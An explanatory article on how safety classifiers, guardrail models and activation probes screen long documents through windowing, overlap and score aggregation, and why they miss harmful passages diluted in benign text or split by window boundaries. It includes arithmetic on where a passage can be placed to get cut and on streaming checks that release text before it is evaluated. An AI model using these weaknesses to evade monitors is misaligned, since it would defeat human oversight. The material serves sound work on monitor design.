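# How Chunking and Score Aggregation Break Monitoring of Long Contexts

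## How do classifiers screen documents longer than they can read?

A safety classifier is a program that scores how likely a piece of text is to be harmful. Companies that offer large language models run these classifiers on what users send, what the model writes, or both. What counts as harmful depends on the operator. It may be a request for help with a cyberattack, or a prompt injection, which is an instruction planted in a web page or file so that a model processing it follows the instruction instead of its user. When the score is high enough, the operator's software intervenes, for instance by refusing the request.

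Many of these classifiers can process far less text at a time than the models they guard. Both process text as tokens, which are words or word fragments, and a context window is the most tokens a model can process at once. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a context window of one million tokens for every model in its latest range. Many Gemini models have windows at least that large, according to Google's *Long context*, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists an input limit of 922,000 tokens. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* describes a classifier for prompt injections and jailbreaks (prompts that try to override a model's safety training) with a context window of 512 tokens, which is less than a page of dense print. GPT-6 Astra accepts about 1,800 times as many tokens.

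Operators close the gap by cutting the document up, scoring the pieces and combining the scores.

### From text to verdict

Mozilla.ai's documentation of SusFactor, a proprietary classifier from the AI-security group 0DIN, gives settings for nearly every step. Suppose a user submits a 10,000-token report.

1. The software tokenises the whole report and discards nothing.
2. It cuts the tokens into windows, stretches of consecutive tokens that the classifier scores in one pass. SusFactor's underlying model has room for 512 tokens, two of which go to markers for the start and end of the input, so each window holds 510. A new window starts every 460 tokens. That distance is the stride, and the 50 tokens that neighbouring windows share are the overlap. The report yields 22 windows, the last of them short.
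3. The classifier gives each window a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the window is suspicious. It carries nothing over from one window to the next.
4. An aggregation rule turns the 22 window scores into one document score. SusFactor keeps the highest.
5. The software compares the document score with a threshold, by default 0.5.
6. The application acts on the result.

A classifier with a window of *W* tokens and a stride of *S* needs 1 + ⌈(*L* − *W*)/*S*⌉ windows to cover a document of *L* tokens when *L* is larger than *W*. The brackets mean rounding up. SusFactor's settings give 1 + ⌈9,490/460⌉ = 22 windows.

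The two simplest aggregation rules score a document by the maximum or the mean of its window scores. Some systems skip the document score and flag the document as soon as any window reaches the threshold, a rule engineers call a logical OR. If all windows share one threshold, this rule flags the same documents as applying that threshold to the maximum score.

Thresholds vary despite the common default. The gateway software in F5's *Prompt Injection* also defaults to 0.5, but F5's sample configuration raises the value to 0.95, and the company warns that lower values cause more false alarms. Astroware AI sets a separate threshold for each category of harm in its HaloGuard family of classifiers. According to its technical report, *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), it calibrates these thresholds on held-out data so that the classifiers can catch more in high-risk categories, though they also make more mistakes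 there.

The operator chooses what happens after a flag. F5's software either rejects the request or tags it and lets it through. Astroware AI's options are to allow, block, route elsewhere, send for review, or log. If the classifier breaks down and returns no score, SusFactor treats the input as unsafe, which engineers call failing closed.

### The kinds of monitor and what limits their length

The classifier in step 3 may be a small text encoder, a guardrail language model or an activation probe. All three have trouble with long documents, but for different reasons.

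A text encoder turns a passage into numbers, from which a final layer computes a label. Encoders are small and fast. Llama Prompt Guard 2, for example, comes in versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and only labels its input as benign or malicious. SusFactor is also an encoder. The length limit of these models is built into their architecture, so an operator cannot raise it by changing a setting. BERT, the 2018 Google model that gave this family its name, learns position vectors for only the first 512 positions in its input.

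Guardrail language models are larger. They are ordinary language models that developers have trained further to judge prompts or responses, and they typically give their verdict as text. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) compares 15 guardrail configurations with 4 to 20 billion parameters; HaloGuard, at 0.8 and 4 billion, is at the small end. The practical limit on input length comes more from training for these models. Astroware AI capped HaloGuard's inputs at 1,200 tokens in its training pipeline and leaves anything longer to the surrounding software. According to the company, most guard models have a window of 1,024 or 2,048 tokens. Some accept much longer inputs, but Chen and colleagues observe that developers train and evaluate guardrails almost exclusively on short text. A model can therefore process a long input without an error message even though the input is unlike anything it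 was trained on.

Activation probes do not process the text themselves. While a language model processes a prompt, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token at every layer. A probe is a small classifier that takes those numbers as its input. In the simplest version, which Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used as a baseline, the probe multiplies the activations *x*ⱼ of each token *j* by a learned set of weights *w* and averages over all *n* tokens:

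score = (1/*n*) Σⱼ *w* · *x*ⱼ

Another function converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, which the software compares with a threshold as before. Probes are appealing because they are cheap. The monitored model has to compute its activations anyway, so the operator pays only for the probe. Kramár and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, estimate that their selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model doing the same job.

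A probe works on whatever the monitored model has processed, so it can cover a million tokens without splitting them into windows. It still needs a rule for aggregating scores across tokens. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie et al., 2025) considers six such rules, including the mean, the maximum, the last token's score, and the highest average within a short moving stretch of text. The last of these reintroduces windows, but they are short, at ten tokens by default in the Google DeepMind version.

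For a probe, the practical limit is the length of the prompts it can be trained on. Activations for prompts of up to a million tokens do not fit in the memory of the training chips, and the workarounds made training on long prompts 22 times as expensive as training on short ones. Kramár and colleagues therefore trained most of their probes only on short prompts and tested them on long ones, including a set of benign prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

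Operators can also chain monitors. The Google DeepMind team tested one setup in which the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than either monitor alone, though the error bars were wide.

### Truncation, separate windows and overlapping windows

The simplest way to handle a long document is truncation, which keeps as many tokens as the classifier can take and drops the rest. It needs only one line of code, so developers can easily adopt it without noticing. *Prompt Injection Guardrail*, by the developer Johnnyagah, offers sample code for a small classifier in which the instruction that prepares the text also cuts it at 512 tokens. The function then returns a verdict without indicating that any text is missing. The same page reports that the classifier catches 98% of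 the injections in its test set, but that figure cannot cover text the classifier never receives.

In *Long text is systematically not detected*, a thread online by June 2024 on the model-hosting site Hugging Face, the user gabrieleai reported pasting an encyclopedia article in front of an injection and getting no detection. A reply, apparently from the model's maintainers, attributed this partly to the context limit of BERT models and suggested handling it with different truncation techniques. This is one user's report about one classifier of that time, but the mechanism is the same as in the sample code above.

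Cutting the text in a different place does not help much. *HaloGuard 1.0* points out that dropping the start of a conversation loses the earlier context and dropping the end loses the most recent message. Either way, the classifier never scores part of the text, and anyone who knows the truncation rule can tell which part.

Splitting a document into windows leaves no part unread, because every token falls into at least one window. In the simplest scheme, each window begins where the previous one ends, so the stride equals the window length. Chen and colleagues tested this scheme with windows of 64, 128, 256 or 512 words, flagging the document if the guardrail marked any window unsafe. For Prompt Guard, Meta similarly recommends splitting longer prompts into segments and scanning them in parallel, but it does not specify an overlap.

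When windows don't overlap, a harmful sentence may be split between two of them. The standard solution is to overlap the windows. F5 does this so that if an attack sits on the boundary between two windows, the intermediate window should contain it. Its default overlap is half the window length, and an administrator can set it anywhere from zero to one token less than the window. F5 notes that a large overlap makes the classifier process the same tokens repeatedly, perhaps without improving accuracy.

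The settings in use differ widely. The table applies each one to the 10,000-token report and to the longest prompt that GPT-6 Astra accepts. The counts come from the formula above and are approximate because each classifier splits text into tokens differently.

| Classifier | Window (tokens) | Stride (tokens) | Windows in 10,000 tokens | Windows in 922,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (Meta), with separate windows | 512 | 512 | 20 | 1,801 |
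| *SusFactor* | 510 | 460 | 22 | 2,005 |
| F5, default setting (adjustable from 32 to 512) | 128 | 64 | 156 | 14,406 |
| *HaloGuard 1.0*, example setting | 1,024 | 512 | 19 | 1,800 |

The classifier runs once per window. F5 processes windows in parallel, in batches of 16 by default, but the total computation still grows with the length of the document. In an example from Astroware AI with larger windows, 4,096 tokens at a stride of 2,048, a 10,000-token input takes about four passes, compared with one for truncation. (Those windows are more than three times as long as the inputs used to train the company's classifier.) Because of the delay, the company intends the method mainly for asynchronous monitoring, where the check runs alongside or after the request without holding it up. An operator who follows that advice may learn of a harmful document only after the model has answered it.

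These settings are part of the software around the classifier, and changing them can change a verdict even when the classifier stays the same. For example, customers can run SusFactor on their own machines with the settings above, or send text to 0DIN's servers, which use a window length and stride that 0DIN does not publish. Mozilla.ai warns in its documentation that the two versions can disagree on very long inputs.

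### Counting the mistakes

A classifier can err by missing a harmful document or by flagging a benign one. In a hypothetical month, an operator screens 10,000 documents, 100 of them harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful documents | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Benign documents | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

Recall is the share of harmful documents that the classifier flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false negative rate is the share of harmful documents that it misses, 10%. The false positive rate is the share of benign documents that it flags, 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. Even at that low rate, more than half of the 189 flagged documents are benign, because benign documents far outnumber harmful ones.

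Lowering the threshold tends to raise both recall and the false positive rate, and it can't reduce either, so choosing a threshold requires judging how much each kind of mistake matters. Kramár and colleagues expressed that judgement as weights. They counted the false positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks. The false positive rate on harmless cybersecurity questions, which are harder to distinguish from attacks, counted less than half as much as the miss rate.

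For long documents, the false positive rate also depends on whether the operator counts windows or documents. The per-window rate is the share of benign windows that the classifier flags, and the per-document rate is the share of benign documents that it flags. The two rates are equal when each document fits in one window. Astroware AI reports a false positive rate of 4.3% and a false negative rate of 9.5% for its smaller HaloGuard model on seven public benchmarks, which it scored one prompt at a time. Neither figure applies to a document of 22 windows or one of 2,000.

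Screening a document in multiple windows can go wrong in several ways. A cut can divide a harmful passage so that no single window contains enough of it to score highly. A short harmful passage can lose its effect on the verdict as the benign text around it grows, which is called dilution. Each additional window also adds another chance of a false alarm.

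## Why not give the classifier the whole document at once?

Some guardrail models accept tens of thousands of tokens in one pass, so an operator could use one without windows or aggregation rules, and no harmful passage would be split. But these models get worse at detecting a short harmful passage as the harmless text around it grows. When Chen and colleagues placed harmful passages in encyclopedia text, average recall across 15 guardrail configurations fell from 73% in documents of 256 words to 23% in documents of 32,768 words.

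### The arithmetic of attention

Guardrail models are transformers, like the language models they guard. Each layer of a transformer updates its representation of a token with a weighted average of information from other tokens, and these weights are called attention. To compute them, the model gives each token a logit, a number that is higher when the token seems more relevant. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all. The weights therefore add up to one, so every extra token takes some attention away from the rest.

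A guardrail's verdict usually comes from the last position of its input. Suppose that at this position every benign token has the logit *b* and every harmful token has the logit *b* + *d*, so that *d* is the advantage of the harmful tokens. If there are *n* harmful and *h* benign tokens, the factor *e*ᵇ cancels, and the harmful passage's share of the attention is

share = *n*·*e*ᵈ / (*n*·*e*ᵈ + *h*)

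If a harmful passage of 100 tokens has an advantage of 2, each of its tokens gets *e*² ≈ 7.4 times as much attention as a benign token. In a document of 256 tokens, the other 156 are benign, so the passage's share of the attention is 739/(739 + 156), or about 83%. If the same passage is in a document of 32,768 tokens, the other 32,668 are benign, and its share falls to 739/(739 + 32,668), or about 2%.

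To hold the share at 83% in the longer document, the model would have to raise *d* from 2 to about 7.3. In general, *d* has to grow with the logarithm of the number of benign tokens. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (Bansal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for a single relevant token. If *m* other tokens have logits no more than Δ below that token's, its attention cannot exceed 1/(1 + *m*·*e*^(−Δ)). If a fixed fraction of the tokens meet that condition, attention to the relevant token approaches zero as the text grows.

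The same problem limits how much a guardrail gains from writing out its reasoning before the verdict. Each reasoning token also draws on the document through attention, so it picks up little from a passage that gets little attention. Bansal and colleagues asked Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters to find one bug in code or one error in a log of bank transactions. Accuracy fell sharply as the inputs grew, and extra reasoning helped mainly on short ones.

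Measured attention falls less than the formula suggests. In the example, the passage's share of attention falls 37-fold. Chen and colleagues found that attention in real guardrails fell three- to fivefold over the same range of lengths, counted in words.

### Recall from 256 to 32,768 words

Chen and colleagues ran a needle test, which places a short labelled passage (the needle) in long neutral text (the haystack) and checks whether the classifier still returns the needle's label. They took harmful and harmless needles, including both user prompts and model responses, from 17 public safety benchmarks. For the haystack, they cut English Wikipedia articles into passages and discarded every passage that at least one of a set of guardrails marked unsafe. The test has 30,400 documents at eight lengths, with the needle at one of five positions from the very start to the very end.

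They ran 13 guardrail models. Two of these, from the Qwen3Guard family, can also label text "controversial", so each appears twice in the results, once with that label counted as unsafe (strict) and once with it counted as safe (loose). For a selection of the guardrails, the table gives the percentage of documents with a harmful needle that each one flagged.

| Guardrail | 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
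|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7 | 81.6 | 81.3 | 78.6 | 68.9 |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9 | 89.2 | 87.0 | 74.4 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict | 87.9 | 84.6 | 80.0 | 62.8 | 33.5 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, loose | 56.5 | 44.5 | 39.3 | 31.1 | 10.3 |
| NemotronGuardV2-8B | 64.4 | 47.3 | 17.1 | 21.7 | 25.1 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66.1 | 37.7 | 25.9 | 15.7 | 14.5 |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4 | 76.3 | 13.7 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
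| ShieldGemma-9B | 41.5 | 21.6 | 6.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mean of all 15 configurations | 73.1 | 60.8 | 43.8 | 31.2 | 23.0 |

Chen and colleagues describe the fall as monotonic, meaning that recall never rises as documents get longer. At these five lengths, that is true of the mean and of 12 configurations. The other three recover a little at the longest lengths but stay well below their recall on short text. NemotronGuardV2 rises from 17.1% to 25.1%, NemotronGuardV3 gains about three points between 16,384 and 32,768 words, and LlamaGuard4 gains less than one point.

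The best performer was GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, which lost 15 points over the whole range. Chen and colleagues also class PolyGuard as robust, but it lost 42 points, most of them beyond 4,096 words. PolyGuard's high recall also comes with many false positives, as it wrongly flags about a third of the safe documents at 256 words. Size does not explain which models held up, since LlamaGuard4, the second-largest in the comparison at 12 billion parameters, ended at 7%. Written reasoning does not explain it either, because GuardReasoner and NemotronReasoning reason before they answer, as GPT-OSS-SafeGuard does, but lost 44 and 63 points.

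Some of the worst results come from inputs longer than the underlying model can handle. ShieldGemma is based on Gemma 2, which has a context window of 8,192 tokens, so its two zeros are expected. But ShieldGemma already misses 93% of the harmful needles at 4,096 words, when the text still fits in the window.

A stricter setting catches more harmful text at every length, but detection still falls as documents get longer. At 16,384 words, Qwen3Guard-Gen caught twice as many harmful needles in its strict setting as in its loose one, but in both settings its detection rate fell by around 50 percentage points between the shortest and the longest text.

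While unsafe recall collapsed, safe recall, the share of safe documents that a guardrail correctly passes, barely changed on average. It rose by 1.3 points in Chen and colleagues' results table, though their text reports a fall of the same size, apparently a sign error. Safe recall rose in 11 configurations because the guardrail labelled more documents safe, including harmful ones. It fell in the other four, by as much as 32 points for NemotronGuardV3. These four often produced output that the researchers could not parse as a verdict, in 36% of cases for NemotronGuardV3 and 40% for WildGuard at the longest length. The researchers counted such output as wrong whichever label was correct. An operator whose software blocks any document without a readable verdict would therefore miss fewer harmful ones than the table suggests.

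Recall also declines in other kinds of text. Chen and colleagues tested six of the guardrails on a smaller set of 800 needles, replacing the haystack with real chatbot conversations, source code or Chinese Wikipedia. Over the same range of lengths, average recall fell from 69% to 27% in conversations, from 84% to 49% in code and from 72% to 39% in Chinese.

### Dilution or length?

A needle makes up a smaller share of a longer document, so a guardrail could miss it because of that smaller share or because of the length itself. A guardrail trained on short text might fail on 32,768 words even if all of them were harmful.

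To tell the two apart, Chen and colleagues built 8,800 more documents by repeating a harmful needle until it filled the required length. The harmful share is the same at every length, so any loss of recall has to come from length.

| Document | Recall at 256 words | Recall at 32,768 words | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful needle in benign text | 76.0% | 25.1% | −50.9 |
| Harmful needle repeated throughout | 85.4% | 67.5% | −17.9 |

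(The averages for benign text differ slightly from the mean of the 15 rows above.) On these figures, length alone accounts for about a third of the loss and dilution for the rest. The split is rough, because a request repeated hundreds of times is an unusual input, and the repetition may make the text easier or harder to classify. Still, a guardrail that flags two thirds of such documents can clearly process text of that length, so most of the loss in ordinary documents must be due to the benign text.

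Recall also fell as the needle made up less of the document. The guardrails caught 73.7% of prompt needles that made up at least half the words, but only 31.7% of those that made up less than 0.5%. For response needles, the figures were 83.5% and 33.6%.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues hid parts of the document from six guardrails by masking, which blocks attention to chosen tokens. They used harmful documents from the three longest settings, about 8,000 to 32,000 words. Recall was 47.8% with everything visible, 70.2% when the guardrails could attend only to the needle and the surrounding template, and 24.0% when they could attend only to an equal amount of random filler. The fall to 24.0% is weak evidence for the researchers' claim that shortening the input does not help by itself, because hiding the needle was bound to lower recall. The rise to 70.2% is more informative, since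 it shows that the guardrails could still recognise most of the harmful passages once the filler was masked.

Even 70.2% may be an underestimate. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) tested masking on a different task, in which a small language model has to find a fact in a long text. At 32,000 tokens, masking the filler while leaving every token's position number unchanged lowered accuracy by 46 points, but leaving the filler visible did not lower it. Liu attributes the drop to long gaps in the position numbers, which do not occur in training. If the masking in the guardrail experiment left such gaps, it may have lowered that result too.

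### Inside the guardrails

Each layer of a transformer has many attention heads, which compute their weights separately. Chen and colleagues averaged the attention at the last position over all heads and layers of six guardrails, and measured how much went to the needle, the haystack and the rest of the input, such as the template. As documents grew from 256 to 32,768 words, attention to the needle fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, and attention to the haystack rose. But in the documents that repeated the needle, attention to it was higher at the longest length than at the shortest.

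The fall is so much smaller than 37-fold likely in part because heads differ. The formula assumes a single advantage *d*, but in these guardrails 5% of the heads supplied between 28% and 52% of all the attention to the needle. If a head has an advantage of 7 instead of 2, then by the formula its attention to the 100-token passage falls only from 99.9% to 77%. A few heads like this can keep the average up while the others lose nearly all their attention to the passage. Safety training strengthened existing heads rather than creating new ones, and mostly the same heads stand out in the ordinary language models that developers turned into the guardrails.

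Some models also counteract dilution by design. YaRN, a method for extending context windows, and the Qwen models multiply their attention logits by a factor that grows with the length of the text. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Shi Chen, Zhengjiang Lin and colleagues, 2025) showed that, in a simplified mathematical model, the right factor grows as the logarithm of the length, which matches the growth in *d* that the formula requires. If the factor is too small, the representations of all tokens become alike, and if it is too large, tokens stop exchanging information.

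The guardrail results partly fit this explanation. At 4,096 words, the four guardrails based on Qwen models caught between 69% and 87% of harmful needles, using the strict setting where there is a choice. The five based on Llama models caught between 9% and 63%. But the guardrails also differ in their training data, and by 32,768 words the detection rates of the Qwen-based ones had fallen to between 18% and 50%.

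The loss of attention also affects the verdict. A guardrail that answers "safe" or "unsafe" computes an output logit for each word and picks the word with the higher one. Chen and colleagues subtracted the logit for "safe" from the logit for "unsafe" to get a margin, which is positive when the guardrail flags the document. On harmful documents, the average margin shrank in all six guardrails as the benign text grew, and in several it fell below zero for many of these documents, meaning the guardrail called them safe. Repeating the needle did not cause the same general fall.

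Attention, margin and recall also moved together across 48 combinations of guardrail and length. After the researchers controlled for length, the correlation was 0.65 between attention and margin and 0.83 between margin and recall. They acknowledge that this does not prove cause and effect, so they also multiplied the attention that the most needle-focused 5% of heads gave to the needle. An eightfold increase raised recall by 6.4 points, while the same change to randomly chosen heads did not help. Attention in these heads therefore does affect the verdict, but 6.4 points is a small part of the recall lost to dilution. The rest of the loss may depend on other heads or on later steps in the computation.

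In Liu's retrieval experiments, however, benign filler was almost harmless. Liu hid a statement that assigned a four-digit code to a noun, then asked for the code. With neutral surrounding text, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters answered at least 96% of these questions correctly at every length up to 32,000 tokens. Accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% when the surrounding text consisted of similar statements, some of which gave the same noun a different code. Attention again predicted failure much better than length did. Errors stayed rare until attention to the right statement had dropped to about 0.35, roughly half its value in a short text, and then rose steeply.

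Neutral text hurts a guardrail and not this model, probably because only the model is told what to look for. The question in Liu's test names the noun, so the model can match it against the text, and the right statement probably gets a large logit advantage. A guardrail has to pick out anything harmful, in whatever words. Similar text also had opposite effects in the two experiments. Chen and colleagues found recall 2 to 4 points higher when the filler was on the same subject as the needle than when it was random. They suggest that related text keeps the guardrail's sensitivity to risk active. In Liu's test, a similar statement could supply a wrong answer.

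### Where the harmful passage sits

Language models tend to give more attention to the beginning and end of their input, whatever it contains. *FocuSFT* (2026) explains part of this by the order in which models process text. Each token can attend only to those before it, so the first few tokens are the only ones visible to all the others, and models learn to put surplus attention there.

The guardrails show the same bias, and it grows with length. Chen and colleagues found that in 256-word prompts, recall was 6.7 points higher for needles at the start or end than for needles in between. At 16,384 words, the difference was 30.9 points. For model responses, it grew from almost nothing to 17.9 points, but only needles at the start had an advantage, and recall at the end was about as low as in the middle. Needles at the end of prompts also lost much of their advantage at the longest length, with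 recall falling from 55.5% at 16,384 words to 31.3% at 32,768.

NemotronReasoning, GuardReasoner and YuFeng-XGuard were the most sensitive to position. In documents of about 8,000 to 16,000 words, their recall was 38 to 44 points higher at the ends than in the middle. A test that placed the needle only at the opening would make these three look far better than they are.

Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, also found harm easiest to detect at the beginning, but in their tests it was hardest to detect at the end. They tested 7- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral, which are general-purpose language models rather than guardrails. They mixed harmful and harmless sentences from social media and Wikipedia comments into a numbered list and asked the model for the numbers of the harmful ones. For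 the position test, a quarter of each 1,500-token list was harmful, concentrated in the first, middle or last third. Detection was best at the beginning, then the middle, then the end for most combinations of model and dataset, although Mistral did slightly better in the middle than at the beginning on two of the three datasets. Their "end" covers 500 tokens, while a needle in the guardrail test could be the last thing in the document, so the two results may conflict less than they seem to.

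In the same study, Ghorbanpour and Fraser tested dilution directly by keeping the number of harmful sentences fixed and adding harmless ones, for a total of up to 200. Recall fell in all three models, and so did precision, the share of flagged sentences that are harmful. These lists were far shorter than a 32,768-word document with one needle, and a far larger share of their text was harmful. Subtle harm was also harder to find than explicit harm.

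The models were better at estimating how much harm a list contained than at locating it. The share of sentences they flagged stayed close to the true share, even as they flagged more of the wrong ones. When they classified sentences one at a time, they missed few harmful sentences but overestimated how many there were. On the dataset of toxic comments, Llama 3 caught 98% of the toxic sentences but flagged 37% of all sentences as toxic, though only 11% were.

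The loss of recall in this study may matter less for a monitor, which only has to decide whether to flag the document. It will still flag a document with ten harmful sentences if it finds three. The result is more worrying for a document with a single harmful sentence, because a monitor that misses that sentence won't flag the document.

### Monitors that read hidden states

Monitors that use a language model's internal state can also fail when they read the whole document. kNNGuard, a 2026 method, needs no training. It stores the hidden states, or activations, that a language model computes at the last token of each of 100 example prompts, half of them acceptable and half not. For a new prompt, it finds the 13 most similar examples at each of several layers and classifies the prompt by their votes, giving closer examples more weight.

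*Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) measured how well this works at different lengths, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful document scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting as half. A perfect classifier has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank documents, so it does not require a threshold, but it also does not measure how many harmful documents a given threshold would miss.

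On a public dataset of harmful content, the hidden-state method's average AUROC fell from 0.742 for prompts of up to 256 tokens to 0.554 for prompts of more than 1,000 tokens (the longest had about 6,500). With Qwen3.5-4B as the underlying model, it fell from 0.777 to 0.587. With Gemma-4-E4B, it fell from 0.706 to 0.521, which is close to random guessing.

Ronchetti gives two explanations. The first is that hidden states change systematically as prompts get longer, so a long prompt no longer resembles the short stored examples of either class. Replacing those examples with long ones raised the average AUROC from 0.554 to 0.722, which supports this. Direct measurements of the shift, from another dataset that tests whether answers agree with their source passages, are less clear. With the Qwen model, the similarity between the average stored example and the average test prompt, both from the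 acceptable class, was 0.840 for short prompts, 0.179 for medium ones and 0.255 for long ones. If length were the only cause, the long prompts should have been the least similar. All the short stored examples came from one of the dataset's six collections, so differences in subject and format probably contributed.

Length can mislead hidden-state monitors in another way. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied activation probes meant to detect injected instructions in the material an AI agent reads. They built a classifier that used only seven numbers, describing the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts. It reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard test without using the model's activations. In that test an injection usually makes the text longer, so a probe can score well by learning to treat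 length as a sign of attack. Standard probes did flag most of the matching conversations that did not contain the injection.

Ronchetti's second explanation is compression. A single hidden state at the last token has to represent the entire prompt, and a short harmful passage may leave little trace in it. AUROC rose further, to 0.828, when Ronchetti used long stored examples and also scored the hidden state at every 256th token, averaging the two highest scores.

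In this dataset, though, the harm was spread through the long prompts. Ronchetti used a separate text encoder to score their first, middle and last 256 tokens, and each part on its own gave an AUROC above 0.8. The fall to 0.554 therefore resembles the loss that Chen and colleagues found when they repeated the needle, where harmful text fills the document and length itself causes the loss. kNNGuard's small text encoder discards everything after the first 256 tokens, yet on the long prompts it alone averaged 0.785, well above the hidden-state method that processed every token. This was possible only because the opening of a harmful prompt was usually harmful too.

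## What is missed when harmful text is split between windows?

Short windows limit dilution because each holds little benign text, but the classifier scores each window without access to the others. Overlapping the windows largely solves the problem of harmful passages cut by a boundary, but it does not help when a document's harmful meaning depends on statements thousands of tokens apart.

### When a boundary cuts a passage

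Suppose a continuous harmful passage of *m* tokens lies somewhere in a long document, and the classifier uses windows of *W* tokens with a stride of *S*. A window holds the whole passage if it starts no later than the passage does and ends no earlier. If the passage starts at token *p*, the window has to start between tokens *p* + *m* − *W* and *p*, a range of *W* − *m* + 1 positions. A new window starts every *S* tokens, so one of them must fall in this range if the range is at least *S* positions long. If the range is shorter, the chance is its length divided by *S*, provided the passage is equally likely to start anywhere. For passages no longer than the window, this gives

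share of placements in which some window holds the whole passage = min(1, (*W* − *m* + 1)/*S*)

The share is 1 whenever *m* ≤ *W* − *S* + 1, which is one token more than the overlap. With SusFactor's window of 510 tokens and stride of 460, passages of up to 51 tokens always fit in some window. A passage of 120 tokens fits in 391/460, or 85%, of placements, and window boundaries split it in the other 15%. Someone who wants to avoid detection may choose the placement deliberately, so it is safer to plan around the guaranteed length.

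In English, 51 tokens is roughly 40 words. Of the benchmarks from which Chen and colleagues took their needles, fifteen contain prompts, and the average prompt is under 40 words in six of these. Seven contain model responses, whose average length ranges from 60 to 272 words, so the guarantee does not cover the average response in any of them.

When a boundary does cut a passage, much of the passage usually stays together. Take the last window that starts at or before the passage and the window after it. The earlier one holds the first *a* tokens of the passage and the later one holds the last *b* tokens. Every token of the passage is in at least one of the two windows, and the tokens in the overlap are in both, so

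*a* + *b* = *m* + (*W* − *S*)

The larger piece therefore has at least (*m* + overlap)/2 tokens. For the 120-token passage, that is 85 tokens (71% of the passage) with an overlap of 50, and 60 tokens (half the passage) without overlap. A passage longer than the window never fits in one, but any passage of at least *W* + *S* − 1 tokens (969 for SusFactor) completely fills at least one window.

The same arithmetic applies to text that a model is still writing. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* describes how its NeMo Guardrails software checks a response in batches. By default, each check after the first covers 200 new tokens and the 50 before them, so the window is 250 tokens and the stride is 200. According to the documentation, the repeated tokens ensure that a check can evaluate a complete sentence that spans two batches, but the formula guarantees this only for sentences of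 up to 51 tokens. The sample configuration for fast responses uses 50 new tokens and 20 old ones, which lowers the limit to 21 tokens, shorter than many sentences.

| Setting | Window / stride (tokens) | Longest passage that always fits | Placements that cut a 120-token passage | Minimum size of the larger piece (tokens) | Processing compared with separate windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (Meta), with separate windows | 512 / 512 | 1 | 23% | 60 | 1.0× |
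| *SusFactor* | 510 / 460 | 51 | 15% | 85 | 1.1× |
| NVIDIA, default setting | 250 / 200 | 51 | 35% | 85 | 1.25× |
| F5, default setting | 128 / 64 | 65 | 86% | 92 | 2.0× |
| *HaloGuard 1.0*, example setting | 1,024 / 512 | 513 | 0% | 120 (never cut) | 2.0× |

F5's default cuts the passage far more often than separate 512-token windows do, but it always keeps at least 92 of its 120 tokens together, while separate windows may keep only 60. So the number of cuts is a poor measure of how much evidence a setting loses.

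When a harmful passage is split, whether its larger piece is enough for detection depends on where the incriminating words are. One experiment suggests that it often is enough. Chen and colleagues ran six guardrails on non-overlapping windows of 64, 128, 256 or 512 words. The 512-word windows cut a 100-word passage in 19% of placements, the 128-word windows cut it in 77%, and the 64-word windows always cut it. Yet window size made little difference to the average F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are. In documents of 32,768 words, the score was 76.1 with the smallest windows and between 77.4 and 78.1 with the three larger sizes. In documents of 256 words, it was 81.5 with the smallest windows and 82.7 when the guardrails read the whole document.

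Smaller windows also reduce dilution, which may have hidden some of the damage from the cuts. And the test placed some needles at the very start of the document, where a needle is cut only if it is longer than the window. Still, if a cut usually destroyed the evidence, the 64-word windows should have done much worse.

A cut can also make harmless text look harmful. If a staff handbook lists forbidden practices under the words "Employees must never", a window that starts just below those words looks like instructions for misconduct.

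Overlapping windows may also catch harmful text too late when the user sees a response as the model writes it. By default, NVIDIA's software sends each batch to the user before checking it. A stricter setting checks each batch first, but a harmful passage can still start at the end of one batch and finish in the next. If the start looks harmless by itself, the software releases it before any check covers the whole passage.

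### What overlap costs

When windows overlap, the average token appears in about *W*/*S* of them, so the classifier does roughly *W*/*S* times as much work as it would without overlap. SusFactor's overlap adds 11% to the work, and F5's default doubles it. At F5's maximum overlap, a new window starts at every token, so with 128-token windows the classifier does 128 times as much work.

An operator can also choose the stride to guarantee that every passage of up to *g* tokens appears whole in at least one window. The stride can then be at most *W* − *g* + 1, and at that stride the computation is *W*/(*W* − *g* + 1) times that of separate windows. For passages of 120 tokens, a 510-token window needs a stride of 391, which adds 30% to the computation. A 128-token window needs a stride of 9, which multiplies it by 14. Longer windows need much less computation for the same guarantee, but they leave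 room for more benign text around the passage, which allows more dilution.

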